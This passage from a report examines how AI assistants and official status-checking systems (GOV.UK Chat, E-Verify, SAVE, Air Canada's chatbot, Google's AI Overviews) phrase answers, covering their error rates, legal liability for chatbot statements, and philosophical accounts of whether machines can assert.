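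For now, the court leaves the decision to her. The Alaska Court System's *Types of Probate* states, "You need to decide which to use." If she delays, she may lose an option, because informal probate is available only in limited situations more than three years after the death.

### A check on the finished answer

Public descriptions of AVA mention no program that checks its answers before users see them. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, does have such a program. The assistant uses Anthropic's Claude models and official guidance to answer questions about tax, benefits, visas and many other subjects. It officially launched in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026 (Government Digital Service, *GOV.UK Chat launches*, 2026).

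In GOV.UK Chat, a model first sorts the user's message. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a separate response to requests for advice, which suggests another way to proceed. For an ordinary question, the model writes an answer from passages of guidance, and another model call checks it.

The engineers added this check after testers who were trying to make the assistant misbehave found problems that better prompts seemed unable to fix. Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024) describes three options:

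- A separate model call for each rule would be flexible and make it clear which rule an answer had broken, but it would be slow and expensive.
- One call that covered every rule would be faster and cheaper, but less transparent, and the long prompt might fail because of its complexity.
- A model with extra training on examples might be more accurate, but the engineers would need many examples and would have to retrain it.

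They chose the single call, which ran on GPT-4o and had good accuracy in tests, partly to meet the deadline for a pilot. They worried about false positives, where the check blocks a harmless answer, and accepted that it would miss some bad answers during a closed pilot. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, last updated in April 2026, describes a version in which the checker returns the numbers of any rules that an answer has broken, which recovers some of the lost transparency.

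Checking a finished answer also makes the user wait. GOV.UK Chat takes 10.7 seconds on average. Its developers would like to show the beginning of an answer while the model writes the rest, but they would first have to redesign some of the checks.

According to Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, the official record of GOV.UK Chat from October 2025, the check filters answers for "any advice that might be given". A test in May 2026 suggests that conclusions about a user's own position still get through. LITRG, a British group that works on tax for people with low incomes, describes the test in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). A tester wrote that their pension was £33,000 and asked whether they had to give back their winter fuel payment. GOV.UK Chat began its answer with "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment."

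The rule depends on total taxable income, with a threshold of £35,000, but the tester had mentioned only a pension, and the model inferred the total from that one figure. The rest of the answer suggested checking the threshold, but someone who read only the first line would have missed this. A filter that looks mainly for recommendations could easily pass that first line, because it doesn't recommend anything.

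Applying a rule to the user's facts worked better on another LITRG question. A tester with £5,000 in bank interest asked about filing a tax return. GOV.UK Chat gave the £10,000 threshold for savings income, noted that £5,000 was below it, and said the tester might still need to file because of other factors. LITRG found the answer comprehensive and useful. A strict report-only assistant would have given the threshold and left the comparison to the user.

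In a third case, the chatbot wrongly told a tester that giving a house to a sister would not lead to capital gains tax. LITRG measured lower accuracy on tax questions than the government had found across all topics, but its sample was much smaller.

The government's latest published evaluation seems to be the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, from March 2026. Accuracy had risen from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, and the assistant answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% applies to the answers it gave, then about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions got an accurate answer, nine got an inaccurate one and 12 got none. Many of the inaccurate answers covered only part of the question. The evaluation has no figures for how often the assistant gave advice or how often the check blocked a harmless answer, so it can't show whether the check's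 benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes an opening screen that reminds people to check answers against the linked sources. Users told the designers that the chatbot felt more capable than they had expected, which is good for the service but may make people less likely to follow the links.

### People who can't afford the next step

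For someone who can't pay a lawyer, a referral to one is often useless. Greacen cites a 2017 study in which only 14% of low-income Americans got the legal help they needed. Runyon cites a survey in which one in four people agreed that courts do enough to help those without a lawyer. Greacen describes a proposal by Julie Mathews and David Wiseman to let non-profit community organisations give unlimited legal help if they charge nothing and follow a set of good practices.

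Maryland already lets lawyers in its court self-help services give limited legal advice. Greacen watched them work and thought their tactical advice gave people an advantage. He still could not reconcile it with the court's neutrality, since a lawyer owes loyalty to a client and the court must be impartial between the parties. His observations are no substitute for comparing case outcomes, but they are more persuasive because he supports the ban on legal advice.

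A court can remain neutral while giving information that helps only one side. In *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), the US Supreme Court found that a trial court had violated the rights of a father jailed over unpaid child support. This was partly because the trial court never told him that inability to pay was a defence, although only he could benefit from knowing it.

The case for neutrality is strongest when people are in dispute. AVA's test questions include "I want to fight the will", and the relative on the other side could consult the same assistant. Advising both would treat them equally, but the court would then be helping both sides of a case it had to decide. When nobody contests the mother's estate, there is no opponent to be unfair to. The better reason for withholding a conclusion there is that AVA might be confidently wrong, and that reason weakens as assistants become more accurate.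 A court that wanted to relax the ban could sensibly start with uncontested estates.

Meanwhile, people can take their questions to a general chatbot, though there seems to be no good study yet of how those without lawyers fare when they do. The Government Digital Service found that GOV.UK Chat scored higher than widely used consumer assistants on government questions, but it compared the accuracy of the answers, not what people did with them. The older reason for the ban may also return, as ABA Journal has reported a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of practising law without a licence. The Canadian province of Saskatchewan has dealt with that issue by explicitly allowing automated services to provide legal information. These services may help someone identify a legal problem and complete a form, but they may not recommend a course of action, and they must warn users to consult a lawyer.

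A court could also work out the common conclusions in advance. *A Summer of Site Visits* (Frank, 2026) describes a portal that the Free Law Project, an American non-profit, is building with courts in Ohio, Arizona and North Dakota. Users can click through a series of steps or ask an AI assistant that draws on the same court content. Court experts test the decision trees behind the steps against real scenarios.

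For the mother's house, the assistant could use buttons to ask whether she recorded a Transfer on Death Deed, whether anyone owned the house with her, and whether it was permanently attached to the land. Three yes-or-no questions give eight combinations of answers, and the court could approve a sentence for each. Everyone who gave the same answers would get the same sentence, and no model would have to write it. A court as strict as Tasmania's might still call the result advice, but it would help the kind of person Frank describes, who arrives at the courthouse with the wrong form, a nearly flat phone and a hearing in twenty minutes.

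## Immigration status: fixed official responses and how they are read

E-Verify and SAVE are US government database systems, not language models. They answer questions about people's legal status from a short list of fixed responses, much as a court could answer questions about the mother's house with its eight approved sentences. Some employers and election officials have treated those responses as final, which has harmed people who were entitled to work or vote.

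### What a mismatch means

Employers use E-Verify to check whether a new employee may work in the United States. They submit the person's name, date of birth, Social Security number, citizenship or immigration status and, for some workers, an immigration number, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *USCIS Updates E-Verify Accuracy Statistics*. The system compares these details with Social Security Administration and Department of Homeland Security (DHS) records.

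If everything matches, the response is "Employment Authorized". If something differs, it is a "Tentative Nonconfirmation", or mismatch. E-Verify's *Tentative Nonconfirmations (Mismatches)* adds that staff sometimes have to search the records by hand, which usually takes less than a day. A mismatch that the worker doesn't resolve can become a "Final Nonconfirmation", and the employer may then dismiss the worker.

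"Employment Authorized" is a conclusion about the worker, but a tentative nonconfirmation only means that two records differ. E-Verify's *Why did I receive a Tentative Nonconfirmation (mismatch)?* says that a mismatch does not necessarily mean the worker lacks permission to work. A worker can get one after changing their name at marriage without telling the Social Security Administration, or because their employer mistyped their date of birth.

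### Who gets a wrong mismatch

The government hired the research firm Westat to measure how often E-Verify returns a mismatch for people who are allowed to work. GlobeNewswire's *USICS Publishes Report on E Verify* (2013) gives the results for the 2009 fiscal year.

| Workers allowed to work | Share who got a wrong mismatch |
|---|---|
| US citizens | 0.2% |
| Permanent residents | 0.7% |
| Other non-citizens | 4.2% |
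| All | 0.3% |

Workers in the third group were 21 times as likely as citizens to wrongly receive a mismatch, although the overall rate looks reassuring. The overall rate had been falling for some time, but only the rate for citizens had improved.

A wrong mismatch does little damage if the worker can correct it, but most of the affected workers in an earlier Westat evaluation did not. The evaluation, cited in the American Immigration Council's *Government Agencies and E-Verify* (2012), found that about 0.8% of authorised workers got a wrong mismatch. That figure is made up of 0.3% who corrected it and kept their jobs and 0.5% who got a wrong final nonconfirmation.

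Westat later estimated that 94% of final nonconfirmations were accurate, so about 6% went to people who were allowed to work. Most of these errors happened because employers had not told workers about the mismatch or had not explained what to do about it. Official evaluations of E-Verify also class it as discrimination when employers fire workers without telling them about the mismatch or penalise workers who are contesting it.

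A worker who is never told about a mismatch cannot contest it, so the mismatch can become final even though nobody has learned anything new about the worker's right to work. This closely resembles semantic laundering.

Official error rates can omit such cases. Forum Together's *Error Rates in E-Verify* breaks down the 383,390 mismatches from the 2017 fiscal year. Workers successfully contested 52,280 of them, and another 3,485 contested mismatches turned out to be correct. A further 324,149 were never resolved, either because nobody contested them or for some other reason, such as incomplete paperwork. The official error rate of 0.15% counts only the successful contests, which in effect treats all the unresolved mismatches as correct. If one in ten workers in the unresolved cases was authorised, there would be about 85,000 wrong mismatches instead of 52,000.

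### SAVE and the voter rolls

The government created SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) in 1987 so that agencies could check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of DHS, now runs it. The American Immigration Council's *Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE)* explains that the system has no status records of its own and searches other federal databases, which may be out of date. According to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, government and nonprofit groups have warned that relying too much on SAVE to clean up voter rolls can remove eligible voters.

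Election offices could use SAVE before 2025 but rarely did. *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* (Friedman and Orey, 2026) lists the obstacles: each search cost money, covered one person and required an immigration number that election offices seldom have. In 2025 USCIS dropped the fee, allowed bulk searches by Social Security number, and connected SAVE to Social Security and State Department records. According to USCIS, government agencies of all kinds made more than 205 million queries by October of that year, compared with 25 million in all of 2024.

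A federal judge blocked the expanded system in June 2026 for violating privacy law, but the Supreme Court let it resume in September while the case continues. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that, according to the government, SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 of them as potential noncitizens.

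Many of the errors come from old records. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune found that SAVE first checks citizenship data from Social Security, but immigrants often get Social Security numbers years before they become citizens. If that record lists someone as a non-citizen, SAVE searches other databases, but it can't always match the person to a newer entry. The response can therefore match what someone put on a form in 2005 but wrongly indicate that they can't vote today.

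The table shows what happened to some of the lists of flagged voters.

| Place | Voters flagged | What later checks showed |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2,724 | At least 578 were citizens |
| Denton County, Texas | 84 | 12 proved they were citizens; 14 had stated on their forms that they were not |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 133 remained on the revised list |
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | 33 remained on the revised list |

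One of the first people on the Boone County list had registered to vote at his naturalisation ceremony, with help from the county clerk's staff.

The known error rate in Texas rose as officials checked further. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune got data from 97 counties, where just over 5% of flagged voters had turned out to be citizens. The state later reviewed driver's licence records. *Texas announces noncitizen voting charges, investigations* (Contreras, 2026) puts the state's total at 578 citizens, which is 21% of the list. *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (News From The States, 2026) reports a similar rate of 22% from a December 2026 study by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank.

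An official holding a list of flagged voters needs to know what share of them are citizens, and that share is at least one in five. The errors are a much smaller share of all voters. Texas ran more than 18 million registrations through SAVE, so it wrongly flagged about one voter in 31,000. Richer (2026), in *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It's Not as Big a Deal*, expects the system's return to have little effect on elections and perhaps to improve the voter rolls slightly, which may well be right about election results.

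### How a flag became a decision

Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division responsible for SAVE, told ProPublica and The Texas Tribune that if SAVE can't verify someone's citizenship, the state must decide whether that person stays on the rolls. The Texas secretary of state's office sent the flagged names to counties without reviewing them, saying it is not an investigative agency. Some county clerks didn't know how to investigate and sent letters demanding proof of citizenship. Each office could truthfully say it was passing on information, and voters had to disprove a conclusion that no official had taken responsibility for.

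Missouri officials went further and told counties to temporarily block flagged voters from voting before anyone had verified the flags. Hundreds of the flags were wrong. When reporters asked Secretary of State Denny Hoskins whether that was a problem, he called it a "good point".

The caution can also disappear when someone summarises the results. The Georgia State Election Board's *DHS Report* presents 2,549 people as "noncitizen registrants identified" on the state's rolls. Most had only applied to register and were never on the rolls, as Groves (2026) reported in *Most 'noncitizen voters' DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all*.

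E-Verify puts "tentative" in the response itself, and some employers still acted as though the matter was settled. SAVE's main caveats are in a separate fact sheet. According to NAACP LDF (2025), a civil rights law organisation, the fact sheet warns that SAVE may return a noncitizen response when the underlying data is old or inconsistent. An official who sees only a list of names would miss that warning, so SAVE is a weaker test than E-Verify of whether hedged wording works.

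Many officials treated the flags as tentative. On its attorney's advice, the St. Louis city election board did not change any flagged voter's status. Utah reported 27 noncitizens and, separately, 25 likely noncitizens among more than 2 million records. Careful wording may have helped in such places, but where it failed, people's protection depended on what the rules allowed officials to do next.

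### Notice, time and a second record

An employer who gets a mismatch must tell the worker in private and offer a chance to resolve it, and has ten federal working days to act on the result, according to E-Verify's *What does it mean if my employee receives a Tentative Nonconfirmation*. The employer may not dismiss or penalise the worker while the agencies review the case, according to the Hawaii Employers Council's *E-Verify Tentative Nonconfirmation (TNC)*. These rules protect workers from immediately losing their jobs over a wrong mismatch, but only if the employer follows them, and workers may not know the rules exist.

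Voters have had less consistent protection. Michigan Public's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) describes a Texan named Nel, who was born in South Africa and became a citizen as a teenager. He got a letter giving him 30 days to prove his citizenship or lose his registration, though he could get it back immediately by showing proof later. Other states suspend voters immediately, according to AP's *Critics fear a midterm purge* (2026). Missouri planned to give people 90 days to reply but had suspended them first, which made the long deadline much less useful because they couldn't vote during that time.

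Deadlines also lead officials to treat a missing reply as evidence that someone isn't a citizen. Denton County's elections administrator, Frank Phillips, followed state instructions and removed everyone who hadn't sent proof in time, although he feared that some were eligible. If 22% of the 84 people on his list were citizens, that would be about 18 people, six more than the 12 who proved it. The other six may have moved, missed the letter or been unable to find a certificate.

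Many voters would have avoided the trouble if officials had checked a second record before writing to anyone. The Texas Department of Public Safety, which issues driver's licences, already had proof of citizenship for 11 of the 97 people on Travis County's list and three of the nine on Potter County's. The state announced its SAVE results in October 2025. *Texas finds some registered voters wrongly flagged as noncitizens* (Contreras, 2026) reports that the state did not tell counties until July 2026 to reinstate voters whose proof was already on file.

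Federal law also bars states from systematically removing voters within 90 days of a federal election, which leaves some time to correct mistakes. These cases don't show which protection worked best because the states differed in too many ways, but the most important choice was probably whether people kept their job or their vote while someone checked their status.

### "Am I here legally?"

Suppose Daniel, aged 29, puts this question to an assistant that can read his immigration file. He came to the United States at nine as a permanent resident. The assistant could accurately report, "Your permanent resident card expired on 4 May 2024." Daniel would probably take that as a no.

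But an expired card doesn't by itself end permanent residence, and Daniel may not need one. Some children who arrive as permanent residents become citizens automatically through a parent and never update their records. USCIS told Congress that this is one of the most common reasons SAVE wrongly identifies someone as a non-citizen, according to The Washington Times (2026). If Daniel's mother became a citizen while he was living with her as a child, he may have been a citizen for 15 years with no record of it in his file.

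A file can support reports of events and dates, but each one leaves the legal question open.

| What the file contains | What the assistant could report | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A receipt | "USCIS received your application for a new card on 12 March." | Whether USCIS will approve it |
| A decision | "USCIS approved your permanent residence on 9 June 2006." | Whether his status has changed since |
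| An expiry date | "The card expired on 4 May 2024. An expired card does not by itself end permanent residence." | Whether anything else has ended it |
| No citizenship entry | "This file has no record of citizenship. Some people become citizens through a parent without a record like this." | Whether Daniel did |

The second sentence in each of the last two rows is a general statement of law, so a lawyer would have to approve it in advance and add it to the assistant's stock of entries. Without these sentences, Daniel could easily make the same closed-world inference as an official who reads a missing citizenship record as proof that someone is not a citizen.

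To go further, the assistant would need facts from outside the file, such as when his mother became a citizen and whom he lived with at the time. It would also have to apply the law to those facts, which in most of the country would be legal advice. A wrong yes could be as harmful as a wrong no. If the assistant told a permanent resident that he was a citizen, he might register to vote, and falsely claiming citizenship on a registration form is a crime. He might then have to explain to a prosecutor that he had honestly believed he was a citizen.

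Follow-up questions were usually safe and helpful in the other cases, but here the answers could put the user in danger. Someone without legal status who types out how they entered the country has created a written admission, and whoever runs the assistant may keep it. Broderick told a conference that the names of flagged voters also go to DHS, which may open criminal investigations, as ProPublica and The Texas Tribune reported. Before it asks anything, an assistant should therefore tell users who can read the conversation. A safer design would print the questions as a checklist for Daniel to take to an immigration lawyer or an accredited non-profit adviser, so that he can use them without giving the assistant his answers.

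GOV.UK Chat can already explain visa rules, but without seeing a person's file. The evidence from E-Verify and SAVE is also limited because it mostly concerns employers and officials reading about other people. Someone asking about their own status may read the same words with more care or fear. Before releasing an immigration assistant, a developer could show immigrants its replies and ask what they would do next, such as stop working, travel abroad, see a lawyer or register to vote.

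## Responsibility: Air Canada's chatbot and whether a machine can assert

Officials in Texas passed on SAVE's flags without taking responsibility for them. Air Canada tried something similar with its own chatbot, and lost.

### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. According to the reply quoted in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), people who "have already travelled" could claim the lower fare by sending in a form within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page that said nobody could claim after travelling.

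Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for about 1,640 Canadian dollars and applied within a week. After months of emails, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link to the correct page. The airline did not pay, and Moffatt took the claim to the tribunal, which handles small disputes in British Columbia.

To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada replied, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, thought this amounted to calling the chatbot, in his words, "a separate legal entity".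 He found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply.

Rivers also rejected the argument about the link, because Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or why they should have to check one against the other. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

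The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada argued its case badly. It relied on its contract terms without giving the tribunal a copy of them, and it provided no information about how the chatbot worked. Moffatt used the chatbot a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, so the chatbot may well have printed a sentence that an employee had written. If so, restricting it to stored sentences would not have helped, because the stored sentence was wrong. Quoting the linked page would have given Moffatt the right rule.

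### Later rulings

In May 2026, a regional court in Munich reached a similar conclusion about Google (LG München I, 2026). It granted two publishers a preliminary injunction over Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that a model writes above the search results. Someone had searched for the publishers' online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. The overview began with "Yes", described the supposed tricks and ended with advice on what to do. Google's model had confused the publishers with other companies. None of the linked pages connected the publishers to those companies, and the first source listed did not mention the publishers.

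German courts give search engines some protection for lists of links, because the operator cannot check every page and people could hardly use the internet without such lists. LG München I refused to extend that protection to the overview and treated it as Google's own statement, because it had its own wording and structure and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.

Google argued that the links made clear it was not vouching for the content, and that users know they must check what an AI writes. The court answered that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if the audience could have disproved it with more research. It compared the overview's users to people who read only the headlines on a front page. It added that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

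The injunction did not require proof that Google was at fault, so the ruling doesn't show that Google was careless. So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that Google was set to appeal. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the company says its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web. This describes the overview in this case poorly, because its most damaging claims were not on the pages it linked to.

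The ruling gives companies a legal reason to restrict an assistant to reports. If Google had shown only links and extracts, the lighter rules would probably still have applied to it. But a café could not rely on those rules even if its assistant only gave reports, because the café wrote the record itself and can check it.

A court in the US state of Georgia had ruled the other way in May 2025. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and the summary included a made-up accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had displayed warnings about errors and the journalist did not believe the accusation. Moffatt, by contrast, relied on Air Canada's chatbot and lost money. The Munich court noted that Google's overview contained no sign that it might be unreliable.

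In another American case, Google failed in July 2026 to get a suit over false AI statements dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). This means only that the suit can continue.

Agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, is another possible basis for liability. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article in a Syracuse University law journal, discusses a chatbot that gave a customer a discount code it had no authority to issue. The customer paid a deposit on a large order, and the owner refunded it and cancelled the order. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, liability depends on what the business led customers to believe the chatbot could do, not on what the business had privately allowed. A café that limits its assistant to reports but advertises it as an "allergy expert" could therefore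 lose much of the legal benefit of the limit.

### What an assertion requires

A court can decide who is liable for a statement without deciding who made it. This report has so far treated the café as the speaker, but philosophers disagree about whether that is right, and the answer depends on what an assertion is.

Timothy Williamson proposed in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that a single rule defines assertion: one must assert p only if one knows p. Suppose you hold one of a million tickets in a lottery that has been drawn, but neither of us has seen the result. If I tell you "Your ticket lost", I am almost certainly right, but you could object when you learn that I was going only by the odds, because I spoke as if I knew. In the invented restaurant chain, one in 900 of the dishes that staff had checked contained peanut. Under Williamson's rule, a waiter who had only that figure could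 say that the risk was low, but not "There's no peanut in this."

The main objection is that the rule seems too strict. A waiter who carefully checks the recipe and the supplier's label, but gives a wrong answer because the factory mixed up two jars, has broken the rule without being careless. Williamson replies that people can break a rule and have a good excuse. Jennifer Lackey prefers a rule that lets speakers assert what it is reasonable for them to believe, provided they do so partly for that reason. In her best-known example, a teacher who believes in creationism teaches her pupils evolution because she recognises that the evidence supports it. The teacher asserts something properly without believing it. If that is right, doubts about whether a machine has beliefs do not settle whether it can assert.

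Negligence law is closer to Lackey's rule than to Williamson's. Air Canada had to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, but it did not have to know that they were true. A company that broke Williamson's rule might owe nothing if it had been careful but turned out to be wrong, and its customer would have no claim if it had been careless but happened to be right.

### Who is speaking

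Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn set two conditions for assertion in *AI Assertion*. The speaker's outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning they serve to represent how things are, and the people the speaker deals with must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first condition, because its outputs serve to continue a text, whether or not the result is true. Further training for accuracy may give its outputs a descriptive function, but the model still fails the second condition, because it has no reputation or money to lose when it misleads someone.

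When users sanction a chatbot by giving it bad ratings or switching to a competitor, the company bears the consequences, as Air Canada did. A dying man who tells his family where he buried the money poses a harder problem for the second condition. He is surely asserting something, though nobody will be able to sanction him if he is lying. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that people can normally sanction creatures of his kind, which is reasonable but makes the condition less clear.

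In *Chatting with Bots* (2026), Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne find weighty arguments on both sides and suggest a middle position, that chatbots make "proto-assertions". They draw this category from the way children learn to assert. A toddler who points and says "dog" is telling us something, but we don't yet hold her to her word as we would an adult. The category fits the way many people treat chatbots, but it doesn't settle how far anyone may rely on a proto-assertion. Many parents would trust a café's assistant about peanuts, though few would trust a toddler.

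In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that present-day models cannot assert. He thinks a speaker normally passes on knowledge by cooperating with the hearer, and that this requires respect, meaning a disposition to take proper account of the hearer's goals and act accordingly. Respect within a cooperative activity has to be mutual, since someone who benefits from it without returning it is taking advantage. So if chatbots had this respect for us, we would owe them the same. He argues that we don't owe them this respect, so they must not have it for us and therefore can't make assertions.

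Almotahari also quotes the best argument against his view, by Freiman and Miller. An airline employee who announces a gate change over a loudspeaker is making an assertion. A computer could make the same announcement, and passengers would learn the same thing. Almotahari would say that they learn it in a different way, perhaps as they learn the time from a reliable clock. But many human assertions involve little respect either. A bored call-centre worker who reads out a refund policy without caring whether the customer understands it has still told the customer what the policy is. Almotahari deliberately builds his account on ideal cases and treats cases like this one as departures from the ideal, but the ordinary cases matter more for a café or an airline.

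On the proxy view, the company speaks through the chatbot, as a president speaks through a press secretary. This view is the closest to Rivers's reasoning. One objection is that nobody at Air Canada may have decided to offer refunds after travel, and the company's own page ruled them out. A press secretary can ask what the president thinks before answering, but a model that writes freely can produce a sentence that nobody in the company has considered, on a subject where the company has no position. This objection applies much less to a report-only assistant, because the company has chosen the record and approved the forms of the replies. The restriction therefore leaves the company with less to answer for, but makes it harder for the company to deny that the words are its own.

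Others think a responsibility gap remains. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does if nobody could predict or control it. In the café example, the owner didn't write the sentence, the developer couldn't foresee it, and the model can't be held responsible for it. But the owner chose to put an unpredictable system in front of customers with allergies, and can fairly be held responsible for that choice. LG München I gave a practical argument for the same conclusion. The publishers could not sue the linked websites over claims those sites had never made, so they might have had no remedy if Google were not liable.

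Assigning liability closes only part of the gap. A café owner who pays compensation for a false answer may have no idea why the model gave it, whereas the nurse Priya could tell a doctor why she suspected sepsis.

### Reading aloud

A report-only assistant might seem to avoid the problem by only reading out what someone else has written. A sentence from the philosopher G. E. Moore helps test this: "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence could be true, since it often rains without the speaker knowing. Yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because the first half presents the speaker as believing that it is raining and the second half denies that belief. The absurdity disappears if the speaker is only reading "It is raining" from a worksheet and then adds that they don't believe it.

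Now suppose a waiter uses each of these sentences:

- "The record lists no peanuts, but I don't believe the pesto is free of them."
- "The record lists no peanuts, but I don't believe it lists none."

The first is a sensible warning, because a waiter who reports what the record says asserts nothing about the dish. The second is as absurd as Moore's sentence, which shows that the waiter does assert something about the record. When an assistant uses the same words, it or the company behind it vouches that the assistant looked up the right dish and read the entry correctly.

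When an assistant copies a line from a guideline or a supplier's label without comment, it is closer to reading aloud than to asserting, provided the audience can see that it is copying. Everyone in a classroom knows that a pupil is reading from a worksheet, but a diner who sees "No peanuts" on a screen, with no quotation marks or source, will naturally take it as the café's own claim about the food.

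Language models can partly make the same distinction. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) tested 11 open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5 with sentences like Moore's, built from 200 simple statements such as "The side gate is closed". It asked the models whether what a speaker had said made sense. Overall, they accepted sentences like Moore's less often than ordinary sentences and more often than flat contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences generally did not make the models accept them more often.

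Next, the researchers had Robin read the first half from a worksheet. The table shows how much this raised the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points. "Reasoning" means the model wrote out its thinking before answering.

| What Robin adds a comment to | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The worksheet sentence: "but I don't believe that" | +53 | +40 |
| The worksheet sentence: "but that's okay" | +6 | +15 |
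| A sentence of her own, "It's my turn": "but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |

The large increase came only when Robin doubted the sentence she was reading, so most of the models were responding to the speech act and not just to the classroom setting.

Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reached their answers by thinking about the speaker. They asked each model how likely Robin was to say various things in 12 situations and, separately, which situations she might be in if she said Moore's kind of sentence. Someone who reasons about the speaker would rule out any situation in which they think she would never say it, but the models often failed to. Without reasoning, they still considered 2% to 34% of such situations possible, depending on the model family. With reasoning, this rose to between 27% and 58%. Qwen models and Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of their written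 reasoning, so they seem largely to have recalled a textbook example.

The experiment suggests that a model used to check whether an assistant's answers are reports or assertions might do well on famous examples and poorly on less familiar ones, such as a question about pesto. However, the experiment used mostly small models and sentences that followed fixed English templates.

The experiment also tested which rule of assertion the models predicted Robin would follow. In one situation, she has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but believes that it isn't. Nearly all the models predicted that she might say it wasn't safe, which fits a rule of asserting what one believes. Most predicted that she would not say "It's safe, but I don't believe it is", though Lackey's rule would allow it. These predictions were about a person, so they didn't test how the models themselves speak. An assistant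 in a café should certainly not follow a belief rule, because the kitchen's record matters much more than what the model has learned about pesto in general.

### What the speaker can foresee

Attributing a statement to a record lessens the speaker's responsibility most clearly when the record is someone else's. If a café quotes a supplier's label and the label is wrong, the supplier has made the false claim, and a parent reading the quotation knows whose claim it is. Citing the café's own record lessens its responsibility much less, because the claim is still its own. Air Canada was in a similar position when it pointed to its own web page to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot had said.

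Attribution also does little to prevent a mistaken inference. Suppose a parent thinks there is an even chance that the staff have checked a dish for peanut, and then reads "The record lists no peanut for this dish." Using the framework that Zheng and colleagues used, we can write her new estimate that they have checked as

P(checked | words) = P(checked) × S(words | checked) / [P(checked) × S(words | checked) + P(unchecked) × S(words | unchecked)],

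where S is the probability that the speaker would use those words in each situation. She assumes that the café would always say this about a checked dish. For an unchecked dish, she expects it to mention that nobody has checked, and to say only these words one time in five. Her estimate rises to

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 83%.

But the assistant uses the same words for every dish with no peanut listed, whether or not the dish was checked. Both values of S are therefore 1, and her estimate should have stayed at 50%. She understood that the sentence was about a record, but she was wrong about what the assistant would have said if the dish had not been checked. The café knows this and she does not.

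The café can therefore foresee the inference, and interviews with people with food allergies show that some read a missing warning this way. The café could prevent the mistake by adding "Nobody has checked this dish." If it leaves that out, it seems fair to hold it partly responsible for what the parent concludes, even though every word was true. The law could support this, because negligent misrepresentation covers misleading statements as well as false ones. No court or tribunal seems to have ruled yet on a chatbot that misled someone with an accurate report.

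It is reasonable to hold a speaker responsible only for misreadings that it could have foreseen and easily prevented. Somebody will misread almost any sentence, and a café that feared liability for every foreseeable misreading might switch the assistant off, much as court clerks once withheld help to be safe. If the assistant adds that nobody has checked the dish and the parent orders it anyway, more of the responsibility is the parent's.

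### Permission to act

Sometimes a person already has the facts and the right conclusion but needs someone to tell them they may act on it. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, van Nuenen (2026) studied how four language models and a Reddit community handle this by giving the models 11,565 posts from people seeking relationship advice and comparing each answer with a top-voted human comment.

The models used terms such as "red flag" and "gaslighting" about as often as the community did, but were much less likely to tell people to leave. In one post, a woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top commenter called this controlling behavior, told her, "You are allowed to have friends," and advised her to start planning her exit. GPT-4.1-nano called her feelings understandable and suggested an open conversation and couples counseling.

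To measure the difference, van Nuenen counted words about leaving, such as "divorce", and words about staying, such as "communicate". The table gives the share of these words that were about leaving. The last column covers 153 posts where at least 70% of the community's comments leaned towards leaving, including cases of abuse, infidelity and threats to safety.

| Source of advice | All posts | High-consensus posts |
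|---|---|---|
| Top community comments | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

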